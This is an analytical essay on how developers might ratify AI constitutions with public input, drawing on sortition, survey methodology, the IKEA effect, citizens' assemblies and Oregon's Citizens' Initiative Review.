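Developers often collect data by showing people two responses and recording which one they prefer. An existing method has a language model guess the principles behind these choices, but Bell and colleagues point out that a single choice can have many explanations. In one case, a user had typed nonsense words and an annotator preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A model might conclude that people like detail, but the annotator had written that the other reply sounded "a little snarky" and dismissive.

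The team's own method draws half its principles from reasons like this one and half from an earlier survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. The team uses language models to turn the comments into candidate principles and summarize clusters of similar ones, then selects the final set with an automated score. It produced ten principles this way and ten with the older method, then recruited 101 people through Prolific to evaluate them.

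Fifty-one recruits saw both constitutions in random order. For their own use, 41 preferred the new constitution, which was based on reasons and stated values, and ten preferred the one from the older method. When asked which should govern AI behavior for the US population, they favored the new one 40 to 10, with one tie. The older method's constitution was almost entirely about style, with principles such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The new one also covered bias, factual accuracy and harm. All 70 written explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for the new constitution.

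The other 50 recruits rated principles one at a time, three from each constitution, without knowing which constitution each came from. On a five-point scale of suitability for governing AI, the principles from the older method averaged 4.44 and those from the new one 4.39, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In an independent test, a developer that only asks newcomers whether they approve of each clause may get high scores for a constitution with serious omissions. Few people object to clear paragraphs or helpful answers, so a constitution made up of clauses like these will easily pass. People notice that it omits honesty and harm when they compare it with one that covers them.

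The 41 people who preferred the new constitution may not have thought it good enough to adopt, because the survey asked only which of the two was better, and the old one was weak. When asked which constitution a pluralistic community could more reasonably accept, 25 people chose the new one, 10 chose the old one and 16 saw no difference. So only about half the group rated the new one higher on the measure closest to acceptability, even though four in five wanted it to govern AI. With a sample of 51, the margin of error on the four-in-five figure is about 11 percentage points.

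The team then trained a small language model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of responses from the model trained on the new constitution, compared with 37 percent from the other model. So the recruits who chose the new constitution because it seemed safer were probably right about its effects, at least for this model.

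Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that still need discussion and ratification. By ratification they mean approval by everyone with a stake in the system, not only the people who supplied the reasons and values. They also warn developers not to treat the automated scores as support, since the scores apply to principles that those people have never seen.

### Separating those who draft from those who decide

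In the Collective Dialogues process, the group that judged the policy was meant to be different from the groups that wrote it. Some democratic reformers would apply this separation to lawmaking in general. *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) proposes dividing the work of a legislature among several groups of citizens chosen by lot, a method known as sortition.

He takes the idea from Athens after 403 BCE. A Council of 500, chosen by lot, set the agenda and prepared proposals for the People's Assembly, made up of whichever citizens turned up. Under a reform of 402 BCE, the Assembly lost the power to pass laws. It could only call for a Legislative Panel of 1,001 citizens over 30, chosen by lot for that purpose, which had to approve any new law before it took effect. People's Courts, also chosen by lot, could overrule the Assembly but could not make laws.

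Bouricius would divide the work in a similar way today. newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition* outlines his model, which starts with an Agenda Council that decides which topics need new laws. Its members are drawn by lot from interested people and serve salaried three-year terms. Others draft proposals, which Review Panels then examine and improve. A temporary Policy Jury, drawn from the population much like a trial jury, casts the final vote.

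One reason to keep the drafters out of the final vote is that a second group can catch their mistakes. Bouricius quotes the historian Mogens Hansen, who thought that considering a proposal twice gave Athens a chance of a better decision and gave citizens time to recover from the effect of a skilled speaker. A persuasive participant in a drafting dialogue has much less influence over a second group that never heard them.

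Another reason is to avoid giving one group too much power. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, lists several dilemmas from Bouricius's essay. Discussion helps people solve problems, but it can also lead to polarization and group-think. If a single body has broad powers, a few unrepresentative members may use them for their own benefit. For example, an open consultation on chatbots and creative writing might attract mostly novelists, who agree that a chatbot should never imitate a living author's style. They would readily approve the clause they wrote. With a new jury, the novelists would also have to persuade readers, teachers and amateur writers, who might disagree.

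Drafting and deciding also suit different people. Drafting takes time, knowledge and enthusiasm, and the citizens who have all three are rarely typical. A jury's job is short enough for people with little interest in the subject to take part. Under Bouricius's proposal, enthusiasts can therefore do much of the drafting while a jury makes the decision.

Bouricius's history is less secure than his argument for a separate jury. He describes Athens as a representative democracy and claims that 6,000 people in the Assembly could represent a population of 300 million as accurately as one of 30,000. That is true of a random sample, but by his own account the Assembly's members selected themselves. In reply to *Sortition Essay in Journal of Public Deliberation* (2013), the blog post in which he announced the essay, a reader warned that the word "representative" risked anachronism. But the case for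 a separate jury doesn't depend on what the Athenians believed about it.

A more serious objection is that people who can only vote yes or no depend on whoever writes the proposal. Bouricius himself notes that undemocratic cities such as Sparta also had assemblies, but that aristocrats controlled the agenda. An AI company that writes the clauses, prepares the background lesson and chooses the question has a similar advantage over a new sample. It could offer a mild clause with no alternative and call the result public approval.

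Bouricius can reply that in his system citizens chosen by lot also set the agenda and review the drafts. A developer can make the same reply only if it gives the public real control over those stages. In the Collective Dialogues process, the organizers selected the clauses, the experts and the arguments in the citizens' statement. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant organizers could make the result less legitimate. They report no pass mark for the third dialogue, and its vote did not bind any company, whereas a Policy Jury's vote would decide whether the law passed.

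A developer could reduce its advantage by letting the new sample choose between rival versions of a clause or send one back with reasons. If the sample sent a clause back, the developer would have to test the revision on another new sample, because the people who asked for the change would have become contributors. A complete run of three dialogues cost no more than $12,000 in recruitment, so a large company could afford to do this several times.

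Supporters of sortition disagree about whether jurors should talk to one another. In Equality by Lot's *Two recent sortition advocacy pieces by Simon Threlkeld* (2015), a contributor contrasts juries that deliberate, as in a modern court, with Athenian panels, which listened to opposing speakers and voted in secret. He leans toward the silent version because one juror's speech could make the group less representative of the public. The published plan for the third collective dialogue is close to that version, since participants read arguments that other people had written and the plan includes no open questions. This keeps a confident speaker from swaying the group, but it also means that a participant who spots a flaw in a clause can't warn the other 999 before they vote.

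## Does support among the original participants run too high?

The 1,000 newcomers in the third collective dialogue gave the medical policy 75 percent support. The people who had shaped it might well have given it more. Chance can produce such a gap when editors pick clauses by their scores. Participants may also favor a text because they helped to write it or because somebody listened to them, and they may know more about the subject than newcomers do. The new sample's figure is the better guide to public support if the gap comes from chance or from having taken part, but if it comes from knowledge, more newcomers might support the policy once they had learned the same things.

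### How choosing the top scores inflates them

The following example is arithmetic, not data. A consultation produces 100 statements, and exactly 60 percent of the public supports each of them. A random 100 people vote on each statement. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

About two-thirds of the statements will therefore score between 55 and 65 percent. A few will score much higher by chance. The highest of 100 such results is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true figure, so the top statement will score roughly 60 + (2.5 × 4.9), or 72 percent. An editor who keeps the ten highest scorers will see average support of 68 or 69 percent, even though true support for every statement is 60 percent.

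If the developer then shows the winning statement to a new sample, about 60 percent will support it. Newcomers will seem to dislike the participants' favorite idea, even though the two groups don't differ.

Asking the same 100 people again won't reveal the error. The winner scored 72 percent because the group happened to include 72 supporters, and most of them will still support it next month. A second vote corrects only mistakes in answering, such as a hasty click.

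Asking the other participants works better. If the consultation had 1,000 participants and only 100 voted on the winning statement, 72 of them in favor, the other 900 have never voted on it. About 540 of them support it, so a vote by everyone would give (72 + 540) / 1,000, or 61 percent. Ratification can therefore remove most of the selection effect when participants first voted on only a fraction of the statements, as they did in Anthropic's experiment and in the peacebuilders' dialogue, but almost none of it when everyone has already voted on every statement.

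A machine-learning team has the same problem when it scores 100 versions of a model on one set of examples and picks the best. Running that version on the same examples again would give the same inflated score, so the team needs a held-out test set, just as the developer needs a new sample.

A developer can also use this remedy without recruiting anyone. It can split the original participants at random, select clauses using one half's votes, and measure support for those clauses in the other half. Both halves took part in the same consultation, so they should be equally proud of the draft and well informed, and any consistent drop in support from the first half to the second is the selection effect. However, the developer then chooses clauses using half as many votes, which makes the choice less reliable.

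The example makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because real statements differ in popularity and many high scores are deserved. If true support varies from statement to statement with variance *V*, and chance adds variance *E*, the best estimate for a statement with a given score is roughly:

average + (score − average) × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Suppose that average support is 60 percent, true support varies across statements with a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds error with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. A statement that scores 80 percent then has true support of about 76 percent, so selection has added about four points rather than twelve.

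Surviving statements in Anthropic's experiment received an average of 139 votes each, and the team kept about a third of the statements instead of only a handful at the top. Chance therefore probably did little to inflate support for most of the statements it kept. It would have mattered more near the cut-off, where a few votes could decide whether a statement got into the constitution. OpenAI's automated method in 2025 was at greater risk of selection bias if it used the same rankings to propose amendments and to choose among them, since a model can generate many amendments and some will fit the rankings by chance.

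### Pride in one's own work

Even without any effect of luck, participants might still rate the draft too highly because part of it is theirs. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) tested whether people overvalue things they have made. Some students at an American university assembled a plain black IKEA storage box, while others inspected one already assembled. All 52 students then bid for the box in front of them. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and took the box home, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them.

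The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. The builders also liked their boxes more, rating them 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.5 for the others.

In a second experiment, with 106 people, those who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for it, but outsiders bid only 5 cents for the same objects. Outsiders would pay 27 cents for origami by experienced folders, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued the experts' work.

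The makers also seemed unaware that others would disagree. When the researchers had 14 more students fold cranes, the students bid 19 cents for their own and predicted that the average student would bid 21 cents. If the same is true of draft principles, a developer can't correct for participants' pride by asking them whether the wider public would approve.

Finishing the work mattered. In an experiment with small Lego sets, people who had built a set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. People who built a set and then took it apart bid 43 and 29 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the last experiment, students who completed a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while students who had to stop two steps early bid 59 cents, even though they had all the remaining pieces.

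A person who contributes to AI principles has usually done a much smaller share of the work than someone who assembles a box. Anthropic's participants submitted about one statement each on average, and moderators and editors then dropped, merged or reworded most of what they received. A participant whose statement was lost is more like the student who took the Lego apart than the one who took it home. Norton and colleagues suggest that joint projects may spread ownership so widely that contributing does little to make each person like the result more. OpenAI's 2025 participants ranked finished answers and never wrote a rule, so they have even less reason to feel that a rule is theirs.

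By contrast, members of a citizens' assembly who spend most of a year on a proposal have finished something difficult, often under their own names, and the results with the boxes suggest that they will rate it generously. But the researchers chose boxes and Lego sets that left no room for personal taste, to isolate the effect of labor. Draft principles do leave room for taste, so a participant may approve of a clause because it contains what she asked for. A developer that treated that approval as bias would be discounting the preferences it had set out to collect.

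Comparing participants who wrote a statement with those who only voted for it would help separate pride in the wording from support for the idea. If the writers approve of the resulting clause at a noticeably higher rate, pride is a likely reason, although they may also have cared more about the idea from the start.

### The effect of having a say

People can also become more accepting of a decision because somebody listened to them, whether or not their comments changed anything. In the best-known experiment on this, published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a production goal. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, others could comment only afterward, when it was too late to change it, and the rest could not comment at all. Students who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who commented too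 late still rated it fairer than those who could not comment.

This complicates ratification. A participant might call the process fair simply because the developer asked for her views, even if the editors rejected all her suggestions. Some of the 89 percent of Moral Graph Elicitation participants who found their card's position fair may have been responding to a patient interview with a chatbot rather than to the graph.

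However, people can think a procedure is fair and still dislike its result. Tom Tyler, Kenneth Rasinski and Kathleen McGraw found in 1985 that whether people thought an outcome was fair explained almost twice as much of the variation in their satisfaction with it as their view of the procedure did. So having a say should inflate answers to "Was this process fair?" more than answers to "Should the assistant refuse this request?"

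Trust rose across the three collective dialogues, even though the last group had the least influence over the wording. This hints that the effect is weak in this setting, but the groups answered under different conditions.

### Assemblies and referendums

Governments have sometimes put a citizens' assembly's proposal to a referendum, so we can compare how the assembly's members voted with how the public voted. Two Canadian provinces held such referendums on their voting systems. Both provinces used first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, so a party can win most of the seats with well under half the vote.

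British Columbia's assembly recommended the single transferable vote in 2004, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members. Ontario's assembly recommended mixed-member proportional representation in 2007. Each voter would have cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party, and additional seats would have brought each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote. *Ontario will vote on MMP* (Santucci, 2007) reported cheers and applause after the announcement of the members' decision. *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation* (Stephenson and Tanguay, 2009) gives the results of the referendums in both provinces.

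Ireland is the usual example of a citizens' assembly agreeing with the public. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) explains that organizers chose the assembly's 99 members at random to be broadly representative of the census by age, gender, social class and region. The assembly proposed changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters changed it in 2018. A smaller British case comes from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Terminally ill adults end of life bill second reading house of commons* (2026), which compares a citizens' jury on assisted dying with two public surveys.

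| Proposal | Members in favor | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia: single transferable vote | 146 of 153 (95%) | 57.7% in 2005, 39.1% in 2009 |
| Ontario: mixed-member proportional | 94 of 102 (92%) | 36.9% in 2007 |
| Ireland: end the existing constitutional ban on abortion | 87% | 66.4% in 2018 |
| Nuffield jury: legalize assisted dying | 20 of 28 (71%) | 68% and 70% in two surveys |

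The Canadian gaps are large, at 38 points for British Columbia's first referendum and 55 for Ontario's, but the two groups in each comparison weren't answering quite the same question. The day before its final vote, British Columbia's assembly had chosen the single transferable vote over a mixed-member system by 123 to 31. Only seven members then opposed recommending it, so most of the 31 must have backed a system that wasn't their first choice. The assembly had also voted 142 to 11 against recommending the old system, so the 95 percent support for the proposal includes people who merely thought it was better than what they had. Participants who lose an argument over one clause in a set of AI principles may likewise ratify the whole set because they prefer it to the status quo.

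The thresholds for passing also make the public look more hostile than it was. British Columbia required 60 percent of all votes, plus a majority in at least 60 percent of the districts. The 2005 proposal easily met the district requirement but failed with 57.7 percent of the vote, even though most voters had sided with the assembly. Ontario's proposal, by contrast, lost badly by any standard. It carried only five of the province's 107 districts, according to a supporter of reform writing in the Canadian magazine Policy Options.

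Many voters had also heard little about what they were deciding. *You Don't Know What You Got 'til It's Gone* quotes the columnist Ian Urquhart, who claimed that most British Columbians voted in 2005 "without having a clue what they were voting on". In Ontario, a general election overshadowed the referendum, and the Policy Options writer complained that odd interpretations of the spending rules stopped sympathetic parties from campaigning for the proposal.

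Political scientists Fred Cutler and Patrick Fournier surveyed Ontarians during the campaign and reported the results in *Why Ontarians said no to MMP* (Globe and Mail, 2007). Fewer than half knew that the new system would make seats proportional to votes, or that each voter would have two votes. Half said at the start of the campaign that they knew nothing about the assembly, and that share hadn't fallen by polling day. People who knew more about the system were more likely to support it.

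Cutler and Fournier then estimated how the province would have voted if everybody had known the main features of the system and the facts about the assembly. They got 63 percent in favor and 37 percent against, the reverse of the real result. If the estimate is right, better knowledge would have closed 26 points of the 55-point gap between the members and the voters. Pride, the members' longer study and everything else would explain the other 29 points.

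But this is a generous estimate of how much learning raised support. It assumes that knowledge produced support, though some people who already wanted reform may have looked for information about it. The imaginary voters also believed that most assembly members "wanted what's best for all Ontarians", so part of the 26 points comes from trust in the members' motives.

Stephenson and Tanguay surveyed 1,000 Ontarians just after the vote and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They too found more support among voters who felt familiar with the new system, and found that these voters connected their views on fairness and proportionality to the choice on the ballot, while less informed voters did not. But too few Ontarians held views that favored reform, so it would probably have fallen short of 60 percent even with a more informative campaign.

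British Columbia's second referendum is some evidence for the pessimists. Before the 2009 vote, the government promised more information, including a map of the proposed districts, and money for registered groups on both sides. Support dropped by almost 19 points. The political situation had also changed, and the assembly's work was nearly five years old, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to better information. Still, assembly members had studied the system mostly in one another's company, while voters in 2009 heard from a funded opposition, so the two groups probably learned different things about it.

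The Irish result is less of a match than it first appears. Policy Exchange's *Citizens' Assemblies*, a critical study by a British think tank, covers 17 cases in which a public vote followed an assembly. Voters rejected the assembly's recommendation in ten of them. The assemblies were more progressive than the public in 15, and support for the progressive option was 25 points higher in the assembly on average. Even for Ireland's votes on abortion and same-sex marriage, where both sides said yes, the winning margin was about 40 points larger in the assembly. (A difference of 20 points in the share voting yes produces a difference of about 40 in the margin.)

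However, the size of the Irish gap depends on which assembly vote one uses. While 87 percent of members voted against keeping the existing ban in full, 64 percent thought abortion should be available without restriction as to reasons. The second figure is close to the 66.4 percent of voters who voted yes in 2018, when they knew that the government planned to allow this in early pregnancy.

Policy Exchange blames the assemblies' composition and group dynamics, and says that tossing a coin would have predicted the public's decisions better. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats an assembly's vote as a forecast, and equally of a developer that cites ratification as proof of public support. It is a weaker criticism of the assemblies' judgment. The tally would look the same if members moved toward reform because the evidence favored it, since they would then also vote differently from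 an uninformed public.

Ireland's smaller gap fits the learning explanation fairly well. Irish voters had argued about abortion for decades and already knew what was at stake, whereas few Canadians had thought much about electoral formulas. The same-sex marriage vote that Courant discusses in *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums* also involved a familiar subject, although a third of the members of the convention behind it were politicians. The Nuffield jury, on an equally familiar subject, came within three points of both surveys. But the jury had only 28 votes, which gives its figure a margin of error of about 17 points, so a similar jury could easily have voted 15 points higher or lower by chance.

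If familiarity narrows the gap, the gap would probably vary from clause to clause. Most people already have a view on whether a chatbot should lie to them. Fewer will have thought about whether it should follow a company's instructions over a user's, and original participants who have spent an hour on that question may well disagree with people who have spent a minute on it.

### A design that separates the causes

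To find out why participants and newcomers differ, a developer needs to compare three groups. It should recruit everyone at the same time and assign them to groups at random, so that the contributors aren't keener or better educated than the rest. The first group contributes to the draft. The second studies the same background material and arguments but doesn't contribute. The third gets no briefing. All three then judge the same draft on the same day and answer the same questions.

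In an invented example, 84 percent of the contributors approve, along with 76 percent of the briefed newcomers and 66 percent of the unbriefed ones. The ten-point difference between the two groups of newcomers is the effect of the briefing. The contributors and the briefed newcomers know roughly the same things, so the eight-point difference between them must come from pride, from having had a say or from the selection effect. The developer can remove the selection effect by using half the contributors' votes to choose the clauses and comparing only the other half with the newcomers.

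The margin of error on the eight-point difference would be about five points with 500 people in each group, but about seven with 250, when the developer could barely tell the difference from zero. Dropout could also bias the comparison, because if a third of the contributors fail to return, those who do may be the draft's strongest supporters. Making the newcomers wait as long before they vote would help, but the developer should still report how many people each group lost.

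The briefing is the hardest part to get right. Contributors learn things from one another that an organizer may not think to write down. If the briefing omits them, some of the contributors' higher support will look like pride when it actually comes from knowing more. A one-sided briefing causes the opposite problem, because it raises support among newcomers without making them better informed. Letting the draft's opponents write half of the material would be a reasonable safeguard.

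Researchers have run experiments with a similar structure for other purposes. Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer described one in 2011 that involved members of the US Congress and their constituents. Some constituents read background material on immigration and joined an online discussion with their representative, others received only the reading, and the rest received neither. The researchers compared how much people learned, but the participants had not drafted anything, so they had no text of their own to overrate. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) examines knowledge gains across 13 experiments on the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a statement about it for other voters. This kind of work can help a developer estimate the effect of a briefing, but not how much contributors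 favor their own draft.

The Collective Dialogues team came close to the full design for AI principles. Its third group could serve as the briefed newcomers. To complete the design, the team could have invited the first two groups back to vote on the same final policy, and shown the text alone to several hundred more people from the same recruitment website. The team did not assign people to the groups at random, but it recruited them all the same way. At the prices it paid for the three dialogues, the extra votes would probably have cost a few thousand dollars.

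## Can people new to the subject judge a draft?

A newcomer in an online survey may spend ten seconds on a clause before approving it. Suppose 88 percent approve the clause "The assistant should respect the user's autonomy." Some of them have thought about when a machine should overrule a person and want it to do so less often. Others are guessing, being polite to whoever wrote the survey, or responding to a pleasant word. If many people guessed, the developer has learned little about whether the public would accept the rule, even if the sample was representative.

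### Answers from people with no opinion

Survey researchers have taken this worry seriously since the political scientist Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that on several issues people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, though they should have matched less well if people were gradually changing their minds. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The responses closely fitted a model in which a minority had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes because they don't reflect an opinion.

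Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that much of this instability came from vague questions. Someone with a settled view may interpret a vague question one way this year and another way two years later. If he was right, people's views are more stable than their answers, but that doesn't help a developer much, since draft principles are often vague too.

For a 1980 paper, George Bishop and three co-authors asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the "Public Affairs Act". The act did not exist, but roughly a third gave a view. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. People who gave a view weren't necessarily answering at random. Someone who distrusts the government could sensibly guess that she would dislike an act with that name. Similarly, a newcomer who has never thought about how a chatbot should handle conflicting instructions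 may answer according to how she feels about technology companies.

Out of politeness, people also tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a bias called acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described a test in 1981 in which interviewers asked a random half of a sample whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked the other half whether they agreed with the reverse. A majority of each half agreed. Because the halves were random, some people must have been willing to agree with either statement.

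A developer can also learn very little from sincere agreement on a general principle. James Prothro and Charles Grigg reported in 1960 that voters in two American cities almost unanimously endorsed majority rule and minority rights but disagreed about concrete cases, such as whether a Communist who had won an election for mayor should take office. A sample that approves "respect the user's autonomy" may likewise split over whether a chatbot should help someone stop taking prescribed medication.

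The original participants have these weaknesses too. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, any tendency to agree would have raised the scores used to select statements for the constitution. The objection applies more strongly to newcomers only because they have usually spent less time on the subject.

### How much the wording matters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to AI. They focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the preferred ones, but they extend the argument to constitutions. Most people will agree that an AI should "be helpful" or "respect autonomy", they write, even if they have never seriously considered either. People may also endorse two principles that contradict each other, or change their answer when a principle is reworded.

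They suggest checking for this with pairs of principles they call logically equivalent, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". But a careful reader could accept one and reject the other. A chatbot that keeps quiet about a dangerous drug interaction arguably hasn't deceived the user, yet many people wouldn't call it honest. If it helps someone write a false job reference, it deceives the employer rather than the user. A developer that treats every mismatch between a person's answers to such a pair as confusion will penalize people for reading closely.

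Ghafouri and colleagues proposed the test for principles but did not run it. Instead, they analyzed existing ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. They chose three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent and compared each person's ratings of the two. The ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71 percent of the 281 comparisons, and by more than 30 in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

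The requests here may not be equivalent either. "Maximize reactor power output" sounds like something an engineer might legitimately want, and a single researcher decided which pairs matched. Still, careful reading is unlikely to explain a gap of 100 points.

For an independent test, though, the averages matter more than the individual swings. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so the wording pushed many people in the same direction. Another pair of requests asked how to find security weaknesses in an app, one by asking what a security researcher would do and the other from a student of penetration testing. On this pair, 22 percent of people moved more than 30 points, almost as many as the 24 percent for the reactor, but the averages were 48 and 49 because some people moved up and others moved down. A developer measuring what share of the public supports a clause can tolerate a good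 deal of this noise, but a word that makes nearly everybody more favorable is a much bigger problem.

Acquiescence is dangerous for the same reason, and some simple arithmetic shows when. If a share *g* of the sample has no opinion, and a share *a* of those people say yes anyway, then:

measured support = (1 − *g*) × support among people with an opinion + *g* × *a*

Suppose that 30 percent of respondents have no opinion and that 80 percent of those say yes out of politeness. If 73 percent of the people with an opinion support a clause, the survey will show 75 percent, which is only slightly too high. But if only 40 percent of the people with an opinion support it, the survey will show 52 percent, and the developer will report a majority when most people with an opinion don't support the clause. If the people without an opinion answer yes or no at random instead, every result will move toward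 50 percent, and popular clauses will look less popular than they are.

The Collective Dialogues evaluation provides some evidence on AI principles themselves, because its three policies overlapped. The medical and vaccine policies both included the doctors' ranking of medical sources. It received 64 percent support in the medical policy and 73 percent in the vaccine policy, where the clause also explained that experts who had reviewed all the research wrote the guidelines at the top of the list. All three policies also called for regular updates. The medical version of that clause, which described the policy as "a dynamic framework", received 74 percent support, compared with 92 percent for the version in the policy on wars and 88 percent for the one on vaccines.

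With 1,000 people in each group, chance can't explain gaps that large. Wording may explain some of them, since people who don't know what a meta-analysis is might be reluctant to rank one above an observational study. The subject or some other feature of the survey probably explains a good part too, because the medical group was less favorable overall. Clauses in the medical policy averaged 72 percent support, compared with 85 percent for clauses in the policy on wars. To isolate the effect of wording, a developer would have to show each version to a random half of the same group.

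It could do the same with a clause and its opposite. If the shares approving the two versions add up to more than 100 percent, the excess is the smallest possible share of people who would have said yes to both:

share approving both ≥ share approving the clause + share approving its opposite − 100%

Suppose 80 percent of one half agree that the assistant should keep a teenager's questions private from their parents, and 45 percent of the other half agree that it should tell the parents about them. Then at least 25 percent would have agreed to whichever rule they were shown. At most 55 percent would agree to privacy but not to disclosure, which is much weaker support than 80 percent suggests.

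Offering a "no opinion" option is simpler. The Collective Dialogues evaluation included a similar option, and the published breakdown implies that about 13 percent of the medical group answered "unsure" about the whole policy, slightly more than opposed it. But Jon Krosnick and his colleagues found in 2002 that offering a "no opinion" option did little to improve the quality of survey data, and concluded that many of those who choose it do so to save effort. Asking some participants the same question again two weeks later would show how settled their answers are, though some may not come back.

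Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other personal traits barely predicted who rated requests inconsistently. A developer therefore can't screen out non-attitudes by recruiting different people, and a balanced sample may contain as many of them as an unbalanced one.

Newcomers do better when they have to choose between drafts, as they did when Bell and her colleagues showed them two constitutions side by side, because they can't choose just by being agreeable.

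### What a short briefing can do

If newcomers lack information, the developer can brief them before they vote, as the Collective Dialogues team did with its third group. A briefing takes minutes, and if it includes reasons on both sides, everyone who approves a rule will have seen an objection to it.

Konya and colleagues also asked this group whether they supported the policy before and after they rated every clause. Support went up in all three runs. The team presents this as basic evidence that taking part changed people's views in the way deliberation is supposed to.

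Learning is a plausible explanation. "A policy on medical advice from AI" could mean almost anything to someone who has only skimmed it. After reading that the AI should refer urgent cases to emergency services and admit that it isn't a doctor, they know what they are being asked to support and may find it more sensible than they feared.

But the procedure could also have pushed people toward yes even if they learned nothing from it. Somebody who has just approved nine of eleven clauses will find it awkward to reject the policy they make up. Being asked the same question twice may suggest that the first answer was wrong. And because most of the clauses were popular, going through them meant saying yes over and over.

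Everyone in Konya and colleagues' study rated the clauses between the two questions, so the result can't show which explanation is right. A developer could test this by having a random half of the sample spend the same time reading the policy without voting on its clauses. It could also write a second policy with a serious flaw in one clause, such as a rule that lets the AI discourage people from calling an ambulance. If people change their minds because they read carefully, support for the flawed policy should fall once they reach that clause. If support rises as much as it did for the sound policy, the questionnaire itself is probably causing the increase.

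The 75 to 81 percent figures for whole policies seem to come from the second question, since the team planned to hold the vote on each policy after the votes on its clauses. They are best understood as support among people who have just gone through the text in detail. This is reasonable to measure, but it will be higher than support among people who have only heard about the policy.

A briefing also has limits that a better questionnaire cannot fix. Konya and colleagues say that their process works only for issues the public can learn about in a short time, and note that everyone received the same material regardless of how much they already knew. They suggest longer sessions with questions to experts, or a chatbot that adapts the lesson to each person. A chatbot would let participants ask about unfamiliar terms, such as "meta-analysis". But an AI system would then be explaining the rules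 for AI systems, and nobody could easily check what it had said in 1,000 separate conversations.

### A panel that studies the proposal on everyone's behalf

A panel could study a set of AI principles on behalf of the public, since few people will spend a week doing so. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, a small group of ordinary voters studies a proposal written by others and explains it to everyone else. The Collective Dialogues team borrowed the idea of a citizens' statement from this process, but concedes that its own version may not meet the same standards of deliberation.

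John Gastil, a communication scholar at Penn State, proposed citizen panels of this kind in a book in 2000. Gastil (2017) recounts in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* that two young activists later persuaded the Oregon legislature to try the idea. The state authorized a trial in 2009, held the first reviews in 2010 and made the process permanent in 2011.

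The proposals are initiatives, laws that citizens rather than legislators put on the ballot. A state commission chooses which ones to review and hires an independent organization to run each panel. The organization draws 20 to 24 registered voters at random, adjusting the draw so the panel resembles the electorate demographically. For four or five days, the panelists question campaigners on both sides and specialists from public agencies, nongovernmental organizations and universities. They also discuss the initiative at length in small groups.

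At the end, the panelists write a citizens' statement of about one page. It gives the most important facts they have established, then what they consider the strongest accurate arguments for and against the measure. The secretary of state prints it in the *Voters' Pamphlet*, which goes to every registered voter in Oregon before the election.

The panel informs voters but cannot ratify or block anything for them. Its members are more like a research team than the Policy Jury that Bouricius wants, whose vote would decide the matter. With 24 people, the margin of error is about 20 points when opinion is evenly divided, so a panel's vote is a poor guide to how the public would vote, even if the public had the same five days of study.

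However, the panels have not always drawn the same line between informing voters and recommending a vote. In 2010 the panel on a sentencing measure opposed it by 21 to 3 and wrote what Gastil calls a scathing critique. Democracy Fund, a foundation that funds the organizers, describes the panels' statement as giving arguments on both sides without endorsing or rejecting the initiative. The second form is safer for a developer, because some newcomers will copy the panel's answer if they learn that 21 of 24 panelists liked a clause.

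### Knowledge and votes

Measure 73, the sentencing measure, is the best-known test of whether a statement can change votes. It raised the minimum sentence for certain repeated sex crimes from between 70 and 100 months to as much as 300, and set a minimum of 90 days in jail for repeated drunk driving. In a September 2010 telephone survey, between 67 and 73 percent of respondents supported it. The panel spent five days on the measure, and opposing testimony revealed possible consequences that even its supporters had not fully considered.

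Gastil and his co-authors then ran an online experiment in which they showed the statement to some Oregon voters and not to others. Reading it doubled the share who were at least leaning against the measure. They also surveyed voters by telephone and compared those who had read the statement with those who hadn't, controlling statistically for other differences. Readers were more likely to oppose the measure, and Gastil describes the association as equally strong.

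The experiment is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned who read the statement. In the telephone survey, people chose whether to read it, and those who read official pamphlets may differ from other voters in ways the researchers didn't measure. Gastil says this second study "yielded some mixed findings", so the two shouldn't count as full confirmation of each other.

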